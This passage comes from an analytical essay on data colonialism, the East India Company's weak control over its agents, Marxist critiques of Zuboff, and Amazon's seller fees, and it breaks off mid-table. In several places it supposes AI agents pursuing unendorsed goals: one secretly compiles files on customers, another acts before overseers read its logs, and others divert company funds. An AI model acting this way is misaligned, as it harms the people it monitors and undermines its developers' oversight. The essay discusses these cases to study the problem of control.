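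Couldry and Mejias had already granted part of this. They told D'Alton that "we personally may even benefit", for example because a badly paid worker in the Philippines has removed violent videos before we see them. They answer that in the order as a whole "a few gain, and most of us lose". That is a claim about net gains, and they give no figures for it. An account of net gains would have to weigh a pension fund's return on technology shares against the damage to the space of the self, which has no price.

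Slobodian's own history suggests that gains among the colonised don't rule out colonialism, because empires regularly ruled through local middlemen who benefited. His objection is stronger against the word "elites". It also adds beneficiaries to the theory, which doesn't help with a case that has none.

### Taking that enriches no one

Such a case is hard to find on their terms, because they use "value" very broadly. They told D'Alton that companies can't sell all the data they collect, but even unsold data can raise a company's share price. That is a real gain for a shareholder who sells in time. But they also say that companies extract value "all the same" by turning life into data. If recording someone's life counts as extracting value, every recording enriches someone by definition, and the claim about who gains becomes empty.

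Suppose instead that value means a benefit to somebody. An AI agent handles a company's customer service and starts keeping files on the customers to pursue a goal that nobody endorsed. The agent reads their messages, guesses at their illnesses and debts, and keeps watching them for a year. Nobody at the company knows about the files or uses them. By the book's definition, these files may not even be data, since no one means to profit from them.

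The customers' loss is the same as it would be if the company had ordered the files. Couldry and Mejias object to continuous monitoring itself, whoever a particular decision affects. Like Zuboff, they oppose paying people for their data, in their case because payment would make the collection look legitimate. Mejias goes further in the 2026 interview and says public ownership of Google or Meta would solve nothing, since the companies would carry on as they do now. So their account of the wrong does not require an enriched elite, although their definitions usually include one.

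The company in the example has the files on its servers without knowing it, and it could delete them. But Arun suggests that dispossession should not be judged by whether someone ends up in possession. She argues that images of stolen land or oil mislead, because datasets also remake people by sorting them into categories. She compares this to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers, which deprives the community of something important even though nobody acquires any piers.

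The theory has the same gap as Zuboff's. A drive to acquire resources may well explain why the company put an agent in charge of its customers' messages, but it doesn't explain the secret files.

### Whose knowledge counts

Their recent work on generative AI is more about knowledge than profit. *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence* (Bruns, 2025) summarises a lecture in Bremen in which Couldry spoke of a corporate capture of the human mind. AI companies have already trained their systems on what people wrote and drew, and now they also train them on how people ask questions and revise their goals in conversation with an AI system. Couldry said that this imposes one version of rationality on everyone, and that specific elites are trying to govern the world's knowledge through it. Yet he also called it "not a revolution from above", because users willingly take part.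 *Predatory AI* (Couldry, 2026), a book due late in the year, continues the argument.

In these statements, companies or officials are still the ones using AI on other people. Neither Couldry's lecture, as Bruns reports it, nor Mejias's interview discusses agents that act against their developers' wishes. Couldry complained that public debate focuses on a distant and perhaps unattainable general AI instead of everyday uses. But the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from an ordinary commercial model, so the problem is not limited to general AI.

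Mejias gives a reason to distrust claims that no human was behind an outcome. He describes an "artificial intelligence bureaucracy" that decides who may cross a border or receive healthcare, and whose officials excuse themselves by saying that the AI made the decision. His warning is fair where officials chose the system and could overrule it, but it applies less well when the system does something its developer had forbidden. The developer is still responsible for releasing the system, but that doesn't mean it wanted the result.

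Mejias also says that it matters little in this bureaucracy whether the decisions are correct. If so, the claim to superior knowledge can govern people's lives even when the people in charge don't believe it. Couldry and Mejias use the term "coloniality" for something similar. They take it from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who used it for colonial ways of ranking peoples and their knowledge that outlasted the empires. In that case, people in later generations kept the ranking going. *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, a critique of the theory, moves further from the idea that people hold the power. It describes the turning of life into data as the product of a complex network whose founding logic is an "abstracted digital rationality".

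A benefits office might reject applicants because of a model's score. After the last official who trusted the model retires, automated systems could keep applying the score because each requires it from the others. An applicant's own account of her circumstances would still count for nothing. The claim to superior knowledge would then survive only as a rule about what the office accepts as evidence, because no one who believed it would be left. Schmitt thought that Europeans really had known better, and his readers could tell him he was wrong. A language model in the benefits office could produce arguments for the score on request, but refuting them all would not change an applicant's score.

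## The East India Company and the limits of control from London

Couldry and Mejias compare today's data companies with colonial powers that took land and labour. Those powers often had little control over the people who took these for them. Employees of the English East India Company ignored orders from London, conquered territory without instructions to do so, and came home rich while the Company was close to bankruptcy. The Company's history may therefore be useful for understanding systems that act against their owners' wishes.

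### The charter and the wait for an answer

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it the sole English right to trade with Asia by sea. Roughly two hundred investors put up £68,373 for the first voyage, according to the sociologist Emily Erikson in *Between Monopoly and Free Trade*. The money paid for five ships and nearly five hundred men.

*Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) uses the term "company-state" for businesses such as the English East India Company, which belonged to private shareholders but had charters that let them raise armies, collect taxes, try criminals and make war on non-European rulers. The Company eventually ruled about a fifth of the world's population. Its powers passed down a chain in which everyone depended on people they could not watch, from the Crown to the directors in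 London, then to governors and councils in Indian ports, and finally to captains and local traders.

Company posts in Asia were often 6,000 miles from London, a journey of six to eight months (Erikson and Bearman, 2006, *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*). Getting an answer from London to a question from Calcutta therefore took at least a year, and punishing someone could take several. The directors also got most of their information from the people they were trying to supervise. Merchants stationed in Asia wrote the reports and ships' officers carried them home, so the two groups could easily agree on a story.

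The directors tried to control employees with oaths and bonds, sums that employees would forfeit if they broke the rules. Edward Barlow, first mate of the *Delight* in 1682, remembered swearing not to deal in the goods the Company kept for itself and giving a bond of hundreds of pounds. He wrote "let their own consciences be the judge" of how people had kept their oath. Barlow later became a captain and traded on his own account. The directors could also dismiss people, and they paid bonuses to captains who came back on time.

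Other companies had the same difficulty. The Hudson's Bay Company, which traded in furs, searched its supply ships and opened its employees' private letters. Even so, its managers wrote to their men in North America that the distance forced them to leave the trade to the men's discretion.

### Captains who stayed too long

By 1680 the Company had stopped trading between Asian ports and left this business to individuals, including its own employees. It allowed ships' officers space in the hold for their own goods on these routes. This was a cheap way to attract men to badly paid jobs in which 15 to 20 per cent died each sailing season.

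The allowance gave captains a reason to stay in Asia when they should have been sailing home. The *Princess Amelia*, a ship of the 1720 season, called at eight ports between Mokha on the Red Sea and Amoy in China. Delays were expensive because the Company leased its ships and paid their owners a fee for keeping them too long. Erikson and Bearman put these fees at up to 36 per cent of a season's profits.

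Erikson and Bearman do not think the directors secretly approved, because the Company's letters are full of complaints about late ships and demands for "quick despatch". The directors had trouble removing offending captains because the ships' owners could sell the post of captain like any other property. The Company did not fully reform this practice until the 1780s.

Erikson later put more weight on what the directors had allowed, describing private trade in her book as a right they granted and crediting the Company's success to the freedom this gave its employees. The two accounts are compatible if one separates the trade from the delay. The directors had agreed that captains could make money for themselves, but not that they could keep a leased ship for an extra year to do it.

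The captains' disobedience helped the Company. Erikson and Bearman mapped 4,572 of its voyages and found that captains seeking private profit had connected Asian markets that had been largely separate. The Company learned more about prices and could turn to other suppliers when one failed. Nobody had planned this. Shareholders, who received a dividend of 8 per cent in most years of the eighteenth century, were in the same position as the port town's feed owner, whose advertising income rises because of a result the owner never intended.

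The Dutch East India Company, which began with about ten times the capital of its English rival, tried harder to keep control. It kept trade within Asia for itself and ran everything from one headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. Erikson and Bearman argue that this closer supervision did little for the company's owners. Officials at Batavia protected existing income, failed to open a direct trade with China and became corrupt themselves. In the 1740s the company copied the English and let its employees trade within Asia. By 1800 it was bankrupt, though Phillips and Sharman attribute this mainly to the cost of governing territory, which had exceeded its trading revenue for most of the century.

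*Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu, 2005) finds that salaries and bonds did little to keep English employees in line, and that private trade combined with the threat of dismissal did much more. An employee making a fortune with the help of the Company's ships and privileges had far more to lose than his salary if dismissed. The directors' best means of control therefore depended on the same private profits that tempted employees to disobey them.

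### The conquest of Bengal

A war could affect the Company far more than a late ship, because it could leave the Company with a country to govern. In 1757 Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's troops in Bengal, defeated the province's ruler, the nawab, at Plassey and replaced him with an ally. The directors in London had not ordered this and could not hear of it for months. The Company's army won another battle at Buxar in 1764, and the following year the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Within a few years the Company had raised land revenue by about 30 per cent.

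William Dalrymple (2015) attributes the conquest of India to "a dangerously unregulated private company" with a small London head office, rather than to the British state. He is right that the company owned the army, but the decisions that led to Plassey were made in India.

*The Company-State* (Stern, 2011) gives a reason not to overstate the directors' innocence. It argues that the Company had behaved like a government long before Plassey, collecting taxes, founding colonies and making war. According to Reviews in History, the book challenges the old idea that the Company became an imperial power "only hesitantly, and barely consciously". The directors themselves ordered a war against the Mughal Empire in 1686, and lost it. So they may well have liked to order a conquest like Clive's. But wanting territory is different from deciding to overthrow a particular ruler, and they had no say in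 that decision.

The directors had even less say over what their employees took for themselves. Clive returned to Britain with £234,000, which Sangam's *‘The Anarchy’ by William Dalrymple* converts to £35 million today. Employees also took "presents" from Indian rulers and others who needed their favour. In 1764 the directors ordered their staff in India to sign promises not to accept large ones. The forms had already reached Calcutta when the council there installed a new nawab in early 1765, but its members took his presents before signing.

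### Famine in Bengal and rescue in London

Roy (2016) notes in *Were Indian Famines ‘Natural’ Or ‘Manmade’?* that two years of erratic rains led to the Bengal famine of 1769–70, and that smallpox made it worse. Estimates of the dead range from about one million to ten million. The historian Rajat Datta prefers 1.2 million, and the demographer Tim Dyson finds ten million barely credible, because nobody had reliable population figures for most of Bengal and many of the missing had moved elsewhere.

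London was too far away to help. John Cartier, a senior official in Calcutta, wrote to the directors in September 1769 to warn them of famine. At the usual speed, his letter would have arrived between March and May 1770, and a reply would have reached him between September and the following January. The worst three months of the famine began in mid-May, so they would have ended before a reply came.

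Some of the suffering came from officials disobeying the Company, and some came from the Company's control over them. In October 1769 the Company told its officials to prevent anyone from monopolising grain, but many of them, with their Indian agents, set up monopolies of their own. Early in 1770 Cartier proposed cutting the land tax by about 7 per cent in the worst areas. He dropped the idea ten days later because the money was still coming in, and the council then raised taxes by 10 per cent to meet its revenue target. A cultivator who sold his last grain to pay that tax suffered because officials were doing their jobs.

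The Company took the tax, while hoarders profited from the grain. According to Dalrymple, quoted in The Quint, Company executives sent £1.086 million (perhaps £100 million in modern currency) to London in 1770–71, at the height of the famine. Many people gained from neither the tax nor the hoarding. Spinners and weavers, who had no stores of food, made up a large share of the dead, and the Company depended on Bengal's cloth.

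The Company's shares had doubled on the news from Bengal, but they collapsed in 1769, when it had taken on too many military and commercial commitments. Monish Borah argues in *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70* that the famine led to the international financial crisis of 1772. That is a lot to attribute to one cause, but the famine did hurt the Company, which by then relied partly on Bengal's taxes.

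The Bank of England had already helped the Company when its directors asked the government for a rescue in December 1772. In a review of Dalrymple's *The Anarchy*, Anthony Sattin says the directors faced questions in Parliament about "presents" worth £210 million in today's money, handed out over eight years. Many former employees were doing much better than the Company. According to the Lowy Institute, men who returned from India rich bought members of Parliament, and sometimes seats for themselves. Parliament, which was about to regulate the Company, therefore included people who had profited from its failures of control.

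### Parliament's attempts at control

In 1773 Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act. The act put a governor-general and a council of four in charge at Calcutta, gave them authority over the Company's governments in Bombay and Madras on questions of war, and banned officials from accepting presents. It also made the directors show ministers the correspondence they received from India.

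The act did not work well. The first governor-general, Warren Hastings, had a casting vote but no veto, and three hostile councillors outvoted him until one of them died in 1776. Meanwhile, the Bombay government had started a war. In 1775 it agreed to back a claimant to the leadership of the Marathas, the strongest power in western India, in return for territory. The council in Calcutta condemned the agreement and negotiated a different treaty. The directors in London then sided with Bombay, accepting after the fact a war that nobody had authorised.

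Pitt's India Act of 1784 was more effective, at least in London. It created the Board of Control, made up of up to six privy councillors who could overrule the directors on political matters. Ministers now controlled the directors, but neither had firm control over a distant governor-general. The act declared that conquest in India was contrary to the nation's wishes. Governor-General Richard Wellesley nevertheless conquered Mysore and took large territories from the Marathas between 1798 and 1805, and London recalled him only after most of these conquests. Phillips and Sharman list the cost of such wars among the reasons the Company lost its independence.

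Captains were easier to control. Their private trade declined after Plassey, and after 1760 more ships sailed to fewer ports. Erikson and Bearman give two reasons for the decline in private trade. The Company now had the resources to enforce its rules, and as its monopoly weakened, competitors reduced what a captain could earn by breaking them.

For officials on land, pay and recruitment seem to have mattered more than any single act. Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, raised salaries and stopped revenue collectors from trading. From the 1850s the Company's civil servants had to pass a competitive examination, whereas earlier recruits had needed a director's favour. Phillips and Sharman think officials who were salaried and chosen by examination were easier to control from a distance. This doesn't contradict Hejeebu, because a salary does little while an official can make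 many times as much by trading. Ronny Choi notes in *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858* that historians still disagree about how well the rules worked, and in particular about how far the Company enforced its penalties.

Parliament took away the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and ended its commercial business in 1833. The politician Thomas Macaulay, who later worked for the Company, found it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders should run an empire. The Company went on governing India for another 25 years under the Board of Control's supervision. After the rebellion of 1857, the Government of India Act of 1858 abolished the Board and transferred the Company's powers to the Crown.

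Crown rule removed the Company as an agent that might disobey, but it did not stop the payments to its shareholders. The act of 1833 had guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year out of Indian revenue, and they received it until 1874. For the last sixteen years, Indian taxpayers were paying the shareholders of a company that neither traded nor helped govern India.

### Losing control without losing the beneficiary

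The Company's owners could thus lose control and still gain, as they did from the captains' voyages and the guaranteed dividend, or lose money, as they did in 1772. Either way, somebody else usually gained. When a captain stayed in Asia against orders, the Company paid for the extra months and he kept the profit. Phillips and Sharman quote the historian George Winius on the Portuguese empire in Asia, where "nearly everybody was making money out of India except the [Portuguese] King".

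Much of what the Company did in Bengal is better explained by profits to individual Englishmen than by profits to its shareholders. The captains' gains also help explain why private trade lasted, since the captains decided where the ships sailed. This favours a theory of colonialism in which elites broadly benefit, as Couldry and Mejias now argue, over one that ties the gain to the firm's owners. It also limits what a critic can infer from a firm's losses, since a company may lose money on a system that makes its managers or contractors rich.

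The famine is a less clear case. Officials collected the tax for the Company, but the deaths of cultivators and weavers reduced the income it hoped to get from Bengal in later years. Much of the harm benefited no one. Still, profit from taxes and grain explains some of the decisions that made the famine worse, so it is far from a case without beneficiaries.

Colonial history can hardly supply such a case because the agents who escaped the directors' control were human beings who wanted money. When they achieved their own aims, a human automatically gained. An AI agent with a goal that no one endorsed could succeed without making anyone better off, and if someone did gain, it might be by luck. The Company's history is evidence that an owner's loss is often another person's profit, but not that this will remain true when the agent is software.

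The directors also knew what their employees wanted, even when they did not know what those employees were doing. They could offer a captain a bonus or threaten a merchant with dismissal because both men cared about money. An AI developer may have to find out what goal a system is acting on before it can predict what the system will do. In other ways the developer is much better placed than the directors were. It can often read a record of an agent's actions within seconds, and it may be able to retrain the agent or shut it down, while the directors could do neither to Clive. These advantages are smaller if the agent can do the damage before anyone reads the record.

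Finally, Company men generally hoped to return with their fortunes to Britain, where Parliament and the courts could reach them. In practice the danger was modest. In 1773 the House of Commons resolved that Clive had taken £234,000 and then praised his services to the country. Hastings's trial before the House of Lords began in 1788 and ended in his acquittal seven years later. Dalrymple thinks Hastings was the wrong man to prosecute, according to the LSE Review of Books (2020). But an official in Bengal still had to consider that he might one day be tried and lose his estate. The AI agents that acted against their developers' wishes in 2026 owned no property, and any fine would fall on the companies that built or used them.

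## Marxist objections to Zuboff and the fully automated firm

Zuboff describes Google's founders as people who could have chosen differently, much as an East India Company captain who stayed in Asia for money could have sailed home on time if he had wanted it less. Her Marxist critics doubt that this matters much. They think any company in Google's position would have come under the same pressure, and that Zuboff condemns one way of making money from data without accounting for that pressure.

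### A deviant business model or ordinary capital

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on the politics of technology, made this objection at length in his review of Zuboff's book. Morozov (2019), in *Capitalism's New Clothes*, calls her early articles "remarkably prescient", but according to the review's subtitle, the book emphasises surveillance at the expense of capitalism. Morozov traces this fault to Alfred Chandler, a business historian and colleague of Zuboff's at Harvard. Chandler held that large American corporations arose because their managers could coordinate production more cheaply than markets did. In a Spanish summary of the review, *Capitalism's new clothes*, cristobalrn (2021) reports Morozov's view that such histories describe companies adapting to new technology but leave out struggles over power. Chandler's critics argued that corporations sought profit and power first, and became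 efficient where that helped.

Morozov finds a modest claim in Zuboff's book, that Google and Facebook harm their users by fighting over data, and an ambitious one, that surveillance capitalism now dominates the economy and its imperatives override the older ones. He thinks she never proves the ambitious claim. Where she lacks evidence, he says, she argues circularly that companies practise surveillance capitalism because surveillance capitalism requires it.

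Morozov's own theory is simpler. Technology companies, like all companies, need to stay profitable over the long term. They try to outgrow their competitors, push costs onto other people and use political influence, and they collect data where it helps with any of this. Amazon uses data from its Kindle e-readers both to recommend books and to show adverts, so the same data falls on both sides of Zuboff's distinction between improving a service and exploiting a surplus. Uber lost billions of dollars a year without relying on advertising. Morozov thinks investors such as SoftBank paid for those losses so that Uber could beat its rivals, and that its data was secondary.

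This theory also accounts for artificial intelligence better than Zuboff's does. If companies seek profit, they can move their main business from advertising to cloud computing or AI without creating a new kind of capitalism.

But "long-term profitability" fits both companies that make money and companies that lose billions, since the losses can be counted as investment in later profits. Unless Morozov can say in advance what a company with some other aim would look like, his explanation is open to the same charge of circularity that he brings against Zuboff's. It does at least identify investors, who could have put their money elsewhere, as the people who have to expect a gain, even if they may never receive it.

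The charge that Zuboff blames a few deviant firms is only partly fair. She writes that surveillance capitalism "can no longer be identified with individual companies", and she accepts that competition and profit maximisation continue underneath the new imperatives. Morozov's criticism of her alternative is stronger. In earlier work she hoped for a "distributed capitalism" in which companies would serve each customer's particular needs, and she looked to Apple to lead it. The companies in that economy would still seek profit and collect data. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* likewise objects that she describes a break with an earlier, kinder capitalism and so leads readers away from the most promising forms of resistance.

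Morozov asks why people should worry more about the customers Alexa monitors than about the workers Amazon drives hard in its warehouses. He wants critics to see capitalism as a set of relationships between capital and labour, between states and money, and between rich and poor regions, and "not just as an aggregate of individual firms". Holmes (2019) quoted that sentence of Morozov's approvingly in *James Bridle*, a post to a mailing list for internet criticism.

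### Users and advertisers

In 2022 Morozov criticised Zuboff for what he called "user-ism". He modelled the term on "workerism", an Italian Marxist tradition whose followers, he says, recognise capitalist production only where they can see workers. Zuboff, in his view, sees only users. She observes that Google takes their data and makes a fortune from advertising, and she concludes that the data explains the fortune. She pays little attention to other sources of Google's profit, such as its engineers' work and the web pages it indexes without paying for them.

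Google's shareholders gain on both Zuboff's account and Morozov's. But if Morozov is right, some of their gain comes at the expense of engineers and publishers, and it could continue even if Google stopped doing anything objectionable to users. Morozov thinks Zuboff would be largely content with a Google that gave up advertising and charged for searches.

The writer Rob Lucas made a different objection in 2020. Google and Facebook earned nearly all their revenue from adverts, mostly bought by other companies. A shoe manufacturer pays for advertising out of its profit on shoes. Classical economists called such costs the *faux frais*, or incidental expenses, of production. Google can therefore earn only what companies in other industries can and will spend. Lucas concludes that such a business can't drive capitalism as a whole, however thoroughly it transforms advertising.

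Lucas applies a similar argument to Zuboff's claim that surveillance capitalists are moving towards total certainty about what people will do. If a hundred families in a town will each take one holiday this year, a hotel and a campsite can't both buy a guarantee of a hundred bookings. People have limited money, so each sale that Google made certain for one advertiser would reduce what it could offer the rest. He thinks it makes more sense for Google to predict behaviour just well enough that several companies will pay to compete for the same customers.

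His argument about certainty seems right as long as the product is advertising. His argument about cost shows less than he wants, because a business can change an economy without supplying most of its profits. The insurers and carmakers Zuboff describes copied Google's methods for their own purposes, and an insurer that monitors how people drive doesn't depend on the shoe manufacturer's advertising budget.

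However, Lucas's point makes it harder to say that "capital" gains from surveillance, because Google's gain is partly a loss to the owners of other companies. Marx expected this division among owners. In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, he writes that capitalists share "the common loot" in proportion to what each has invested while business is good, but that competition becomes "a fight among hostile brothers" once there are losses to share.

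### How competition compels an owner

In a hypothetical city, two companies, Adler and Birch, deliver groceries. Each makes 1,000 deliveries a week, charging $10 and spending $9 on each, for a weekly profit of $1,000. A software firm then offers a system that tracks drivers minute by minute and records when customers are at home. Drivers waste less time, and the cost of a delivery falls to $8, including the price of the software.

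Adler's owner buys the system. Birch's owner thinks it is wrong to follow people around all day and declines. At first she loses nothing, since she still earns $1,000 while Adler earns $2,000. But Adler can now afford to lower its price, and when it does, Birch has to match it or lose its customers.

| Stage | Price | Adler's weekly profit | Birch's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company tracks | $10.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
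| Adler tracks | $10.00 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Adler cuts its price and Birch matches it | $9.50 | $1,500 | $500 |
| Adler cuts again and Birch matches it | $8.90 | $900 | −$100 |

Adler's owner accepts the poor weeks in the last row because he expects to make all 2,000 deliveries once Birch closes, which would earn him $1,800. Birch's owner uses up her savings and closes the business. Nobody has ordered her to track her drivers, and her reasons for refusing have no effect on the price.

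Adler's advantage doesn't last either. A new company, Cole, buys the same software and takes half the deliveries, and the price settles at $8.80. Adler now earns $800 a week, less than he did before the tracking began. He can't go back to the old way, because at $9 a delivery he would lose money, as Birch did. He would be $200 a week better off if every company had been bound from the start not to use the software.

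Marx thought capitalism normally works through this kind of impersonal compulsion. In his account, falling prices drive each capitalist to adopt new machines and methods, and the system as a whole imposes itself on them "as a blind law" instead of coming under their joint control. In the preface to the first volume of *Capital*, he says he treats capitalists as bearers of economic relations and does not hold the individual responsible for those relations.

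Later Marxists disagree about what compels people in capitalism. Moishe Postone, in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), argued that people are subject to abstract standards that their own work creates. On this view, Adler's software resets the standard cost of a delivery, and everyone then has to meet it. William Clare Roberts objects in *Marx's Inferno* (2017) that abstractions do not rule anybody. He reads Marx as saying that people in a market are at the mercy of other people's decisions, which reach them as prices and which nobody has to justify to them. On his reading, Birch's owner is at the mercy of Adler's owner and of customers who prefer to save 50 cents.

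Søren Mau's *Mute Compulsion* (2023) takes its title from Marx's phrase for a power that works without violence or ideology, by controlling what people need to live. Mau distinguishes the pressure that competing companies put on one another from the power of owners over workers, and he thinks capital needs both. Zuboff's instrumentarian power also works without violence or ideology, but it depends on watching people. The pressure on Birch's owner would have been the same if nobody had watched her.

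Owners are not victims in the way that other people are. Adler's owner is under pressure he did not choose, but he still gets $800 a week for it, while his drivers get a system that tracks them even when they go to the toilet. Owners also have more to lose, and Marx writes in *Capital Vol. III Part V* that after every crisis, the English factory districts had plenty of ruined manufacturers willing to manage their own former factories for low wages.

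People can still gain when compulsion is impersonal. Customers save $1.20 on every delivery, partly because drivers are tracked, and the software firm has two clients. But a critic can't infer from a company's surveillance that its owners have profited.

The strength of the compulsion depends on the market. Birch would have stayed in business if her customers had been willing to pay extra for untracked deliveries. Google faced less severe pressure once it dominated search, although its investors had put comparable pressure on it in 2000. The Marxist account works best for companies with thin profits and many rivals, and few of the companies Zuboff writes about are like that.

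### A company without workers

Marx used the term "surplus value" for the value that workers add beyond their wages, and he took it to be the source of all profit. This seems to imply that a company with no workers could make no profit. Yet in a passage from the third volume of *Capital* that Morozov quotes in 2022, Marx considers a capitalist who employs "not a single worker". He concludes that this capitalist would draw profit from unpaid labour just as much as one who spent his entire capital on wages. (He calls both cases exaggerated.)

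The explanation lies in how investors move their money. In *Capital Vol. III Part II*, Marx describes a capital of 100 as 80c + 20v, with 80 spent on machines and materials and 20 on wages. If workers produce as much surplus value as they receive in wages, this capital yields a profit of 20, or 20 per cent. Three companies in different industries might each have a capital of 100 and use it up in a year.

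| Company | Machines and materials | Wages | Surplus value its workers produce | Profit after competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Printer | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Automated car wash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If each company sold its product for exactly the value it contained, the bakery would make 40 per cent and the car wash nothing. Investors would then leave car washes for bakeries. With fewer car washes and more bread, the price of a wash would rise and the price of bread would fall, until the same amount of capital earned about the same everywhere. The three companies' workers produce 60 in surplus value on a total capital of 300, so the average profit is 20 per cent. Marx writes the resulting price as

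$$k + kp'$$

where $k$ is the cost and $p'$ the average rate of profit. Each company sells its yearly output for 120. As *Capital Vol. III Part II* puts it, capitals of equal size receive equal shares of the total surplus value, whatever they are made up of. The car wash's owner thus lives partly off the bakers' work without ever having met a baker.

Morozov borrows the automated car wash from an earlier debate and uses it against theorists who assume that a company with no workers must be living off rent. The same thought appears in his interview *No, It's Not Techno-Feudalism. It's Still Capitalism*, whose introduction advises Marxists to "drop the factory bias". Whether large technology companies earn profit or rent is still in dispute, and the economist Cédric Durand, in *Where is digital technology taking us*, cites falling investment and slowing productivity against Morozov's view.

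Most economists deny that labour is the source of all profit, and even Marx's sympathetic readers have argued for over a century about how he derives prices from values. Under almost any theory, an automated car wash can make a profit, because its customers earn their money elsewhere.

Unlike the other versions, Marx's implies that one company can do without workers and still make a profit, but a whole economy can't. If the bakery and the printer also replaced their workers, there would be no surplus value to share out. His theory of profit therefore seems to depend more on workers than on an owner. Kulveit and colleagues forecast that labour's share of income will drift towards zero, which for Marx would end in an economy that produced goods without producing surplus value. Such an economy might oppress people, but not by exploiting their labour.

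### Removing the capitalist as well

Marx had already described businesses that run without the capitalist's daily involvement. When a manufacturer borrows money, the lender receives part of the profit as interest and the manufacturer keeps the rest, which Marx calls "profit of enterprise". Large companies then hire salaried managers to do the manufacturer's work. Marx compares the manager to a conductor, who need not own the orchestra's instruments, and writes that in a company with shareholders and a salaried manager "the capitalist disappears as superfluous from the production process".

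The capitalist still had a claim on the profit. The London and Westminster Bank paid its shareholders a dividend of 30 per cent in 1863, though they did none of its banking. The East India Company's shareholders kept their dividend after the Company had stopped governing India. If the car wash dismissed its manager and put an AI system in charge, it would have no workers or managers, but the profit would still belong to the shareholders.

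Taking away the claim requires a change in ownership. Marx discusses English co-operative factories, where the workers hired the manager and kept the profit, which by their accounts was above the average. Engels, who edited the volume after Marx's death, added a note about a bankrupt manufacturer whose former workers took over his factory and hired him to run it. These factories had no capitalist, but their workers held the claim, so it still belonged to people.

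A case without people would be two automated companies that each own all the shares in the other. The last human shareholders sold their shares years ago, and AI systems run both companies and spend all the profit on more machines. (Many countries restrict such arrangements and require human directors, but the law is not the issue here.) Each company has a claim on the other's profit, so tracing the claims would never lead to a person.

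One answer is that this is no longer capital. Marx describes interest as expressing a "personal power" over labour, and ownership as a means of appropriating what others produce. Nobody in the ring has such a power or could ever spend the proceeds. A defender of this answer can add that a bank, a landlord or a tax office usually has a claim on a real company, so a human beneficiary would turn up eventually. That is probably true of every company that exists today, but it doesn't explain why accumulation would be impossible without such a person.

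The other answer is that capital needs only separate units that compete. Marx ridicules the idea that capitalists could solve their problems by consuming one another's goods, since the point of the system is "expanding the value of the capital, not consuming it". An owner who reinvests all his profits until he dies behaves just as the ring does. Adler's owner, facing a price of $8.80, does not need to know whether anybody owns Cole.

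The absence of owners might even add to the pressure. Suppose the ring and an ordinary company both earn 20 per cent a year, but the ring reinvests all of it while the company pays half to its shareholders. After ten years, 100 of capital would grow to about 619 in the ring and about 259 in the company. If size brings lower costs, the company's shareholders will soon have to give up their dividends or lose the business.

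As an explanation of what companies do, the answer that requires only competing units is more convincing. Rivals would feel the same pressure from the ring as from a company full of millionaires, and so would anyone whom the ring tracked. But a Marxist who accepts it can no longer complain, in this case, that a few people grow rich on everyone else's work. What remains is the complaint in Marx's phrase about a blind law, that people live under an economy which they made and don't control. That complaint needs no beneficiary. (Whether being subject to such a system counts as domination is a further question, and on Roberts's reading it is awkward that no person's decisions lie behind the ring's prices.)

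Competition can also explain only so much about AI systems with aims of their own. A market tests whether a company covers its costs, regardless of its purpose. An AI manager that kept costs down to fund a project nobody endorsed would pass this test as well as one that pursued profit for its own sake. At $8.80 a delivery, it would have little to spend on the project. In a company with large profits and weak rivals, it would have a lot to spend, and impersonal compulsion would explain very little of what it did.

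### Why Zuboff might still name companies

Zuboff could accept much of this and still think that her critics have made politics harder, because a court can issue an order to Google but not to capital. She recalls that Americans a century ago used their power as workers and customers to win laws that restrained industrial capitalism. Those laws applied to particular employers, and inspectors enforced them at particular factories. Explaining owners' conduct by pressures they did not choose may also give them an excuse for it.

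The example of the delivery companies supports Zuboff up to a point. If the city had banned the tracking of drivers from the start, Birch would have stayed open and Adler would have earned $1,000 a week instead of $800, without anyone having to abolish competition. But the ban would have had to cover every delivery company, including Cole, which did not exist when the trouble began. A campaign that named only Adler might have shamed its owner into giving up the software, and Cole would then have driven him out of business, as he had driven out Birch.

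Morozov would add that companies under the same pressure would look for savings elsewhere, perhaps in wages, and that a law against tracking would not protect anyone from that. He wants collective rights and an internet built on cooperation instead of profit. His argument is a reason to ask for more than Zuboff does, but even his more ambitious programme would need authorities that could tell particular companies what to do.

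The ring of automated companies would be a harder target. A court could still name both companies and send officers to disconnect their machines. A fine would leave them less money for expansion, but there would be no shareholder to lose a dividend and put pressure on the management.

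## Amazon's marketplace and the theories of cloud rent and the vectoralist class

Competition explained most of what the two grocery delivery companies did, regardless of who owned them. A business that sells through Amazon also has competitors, but it has to pay Amazon for the chance to compete. Some critics think such payments now give companies more power than profit does. Their theories start from ownership because the payments go to whoever owns the marketplace.

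### One sale on Amazon

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), sellers pay Amazon four main fees: a selling fee, a commission on each sale (the "referral fee"), a charge for storing and delivering the goods ("fulfilment"), and advertising. The last two are optional, but the FTC says that most sellers need them to sell much.

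Under Amazon's *Standard selling fees*, a seller of 400 sets of wooden spoons a month at $20 a set would pay $39.99 a month, or about ten cents a set, plus a referral fee of 15 per cent, or $3 a set. Fulfilment fees depend on size and weight. Amazon announced that a 3.5 per cent surcharge on them from April 2026 would average 17 cents an item, which implies an average fulfilment fee of about $4.86, or $5.03 with the surcharge.

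She also has to bid for advertising. Morton's *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges* describes an example from Amazon's training materials in which three sellers bid 75, 60 and 45 cents for a click. The highest bidder wins and pays about 61 cents, just enough to beat the next bid. The FTC now alleges that winners have usually paid their whole bid. If the spoon seller pays 75 cents a click and needs four clicks to sell a set, advertising costs her $3 a set.

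| Part of the $20 | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling fee | $0.10 | Amazon |
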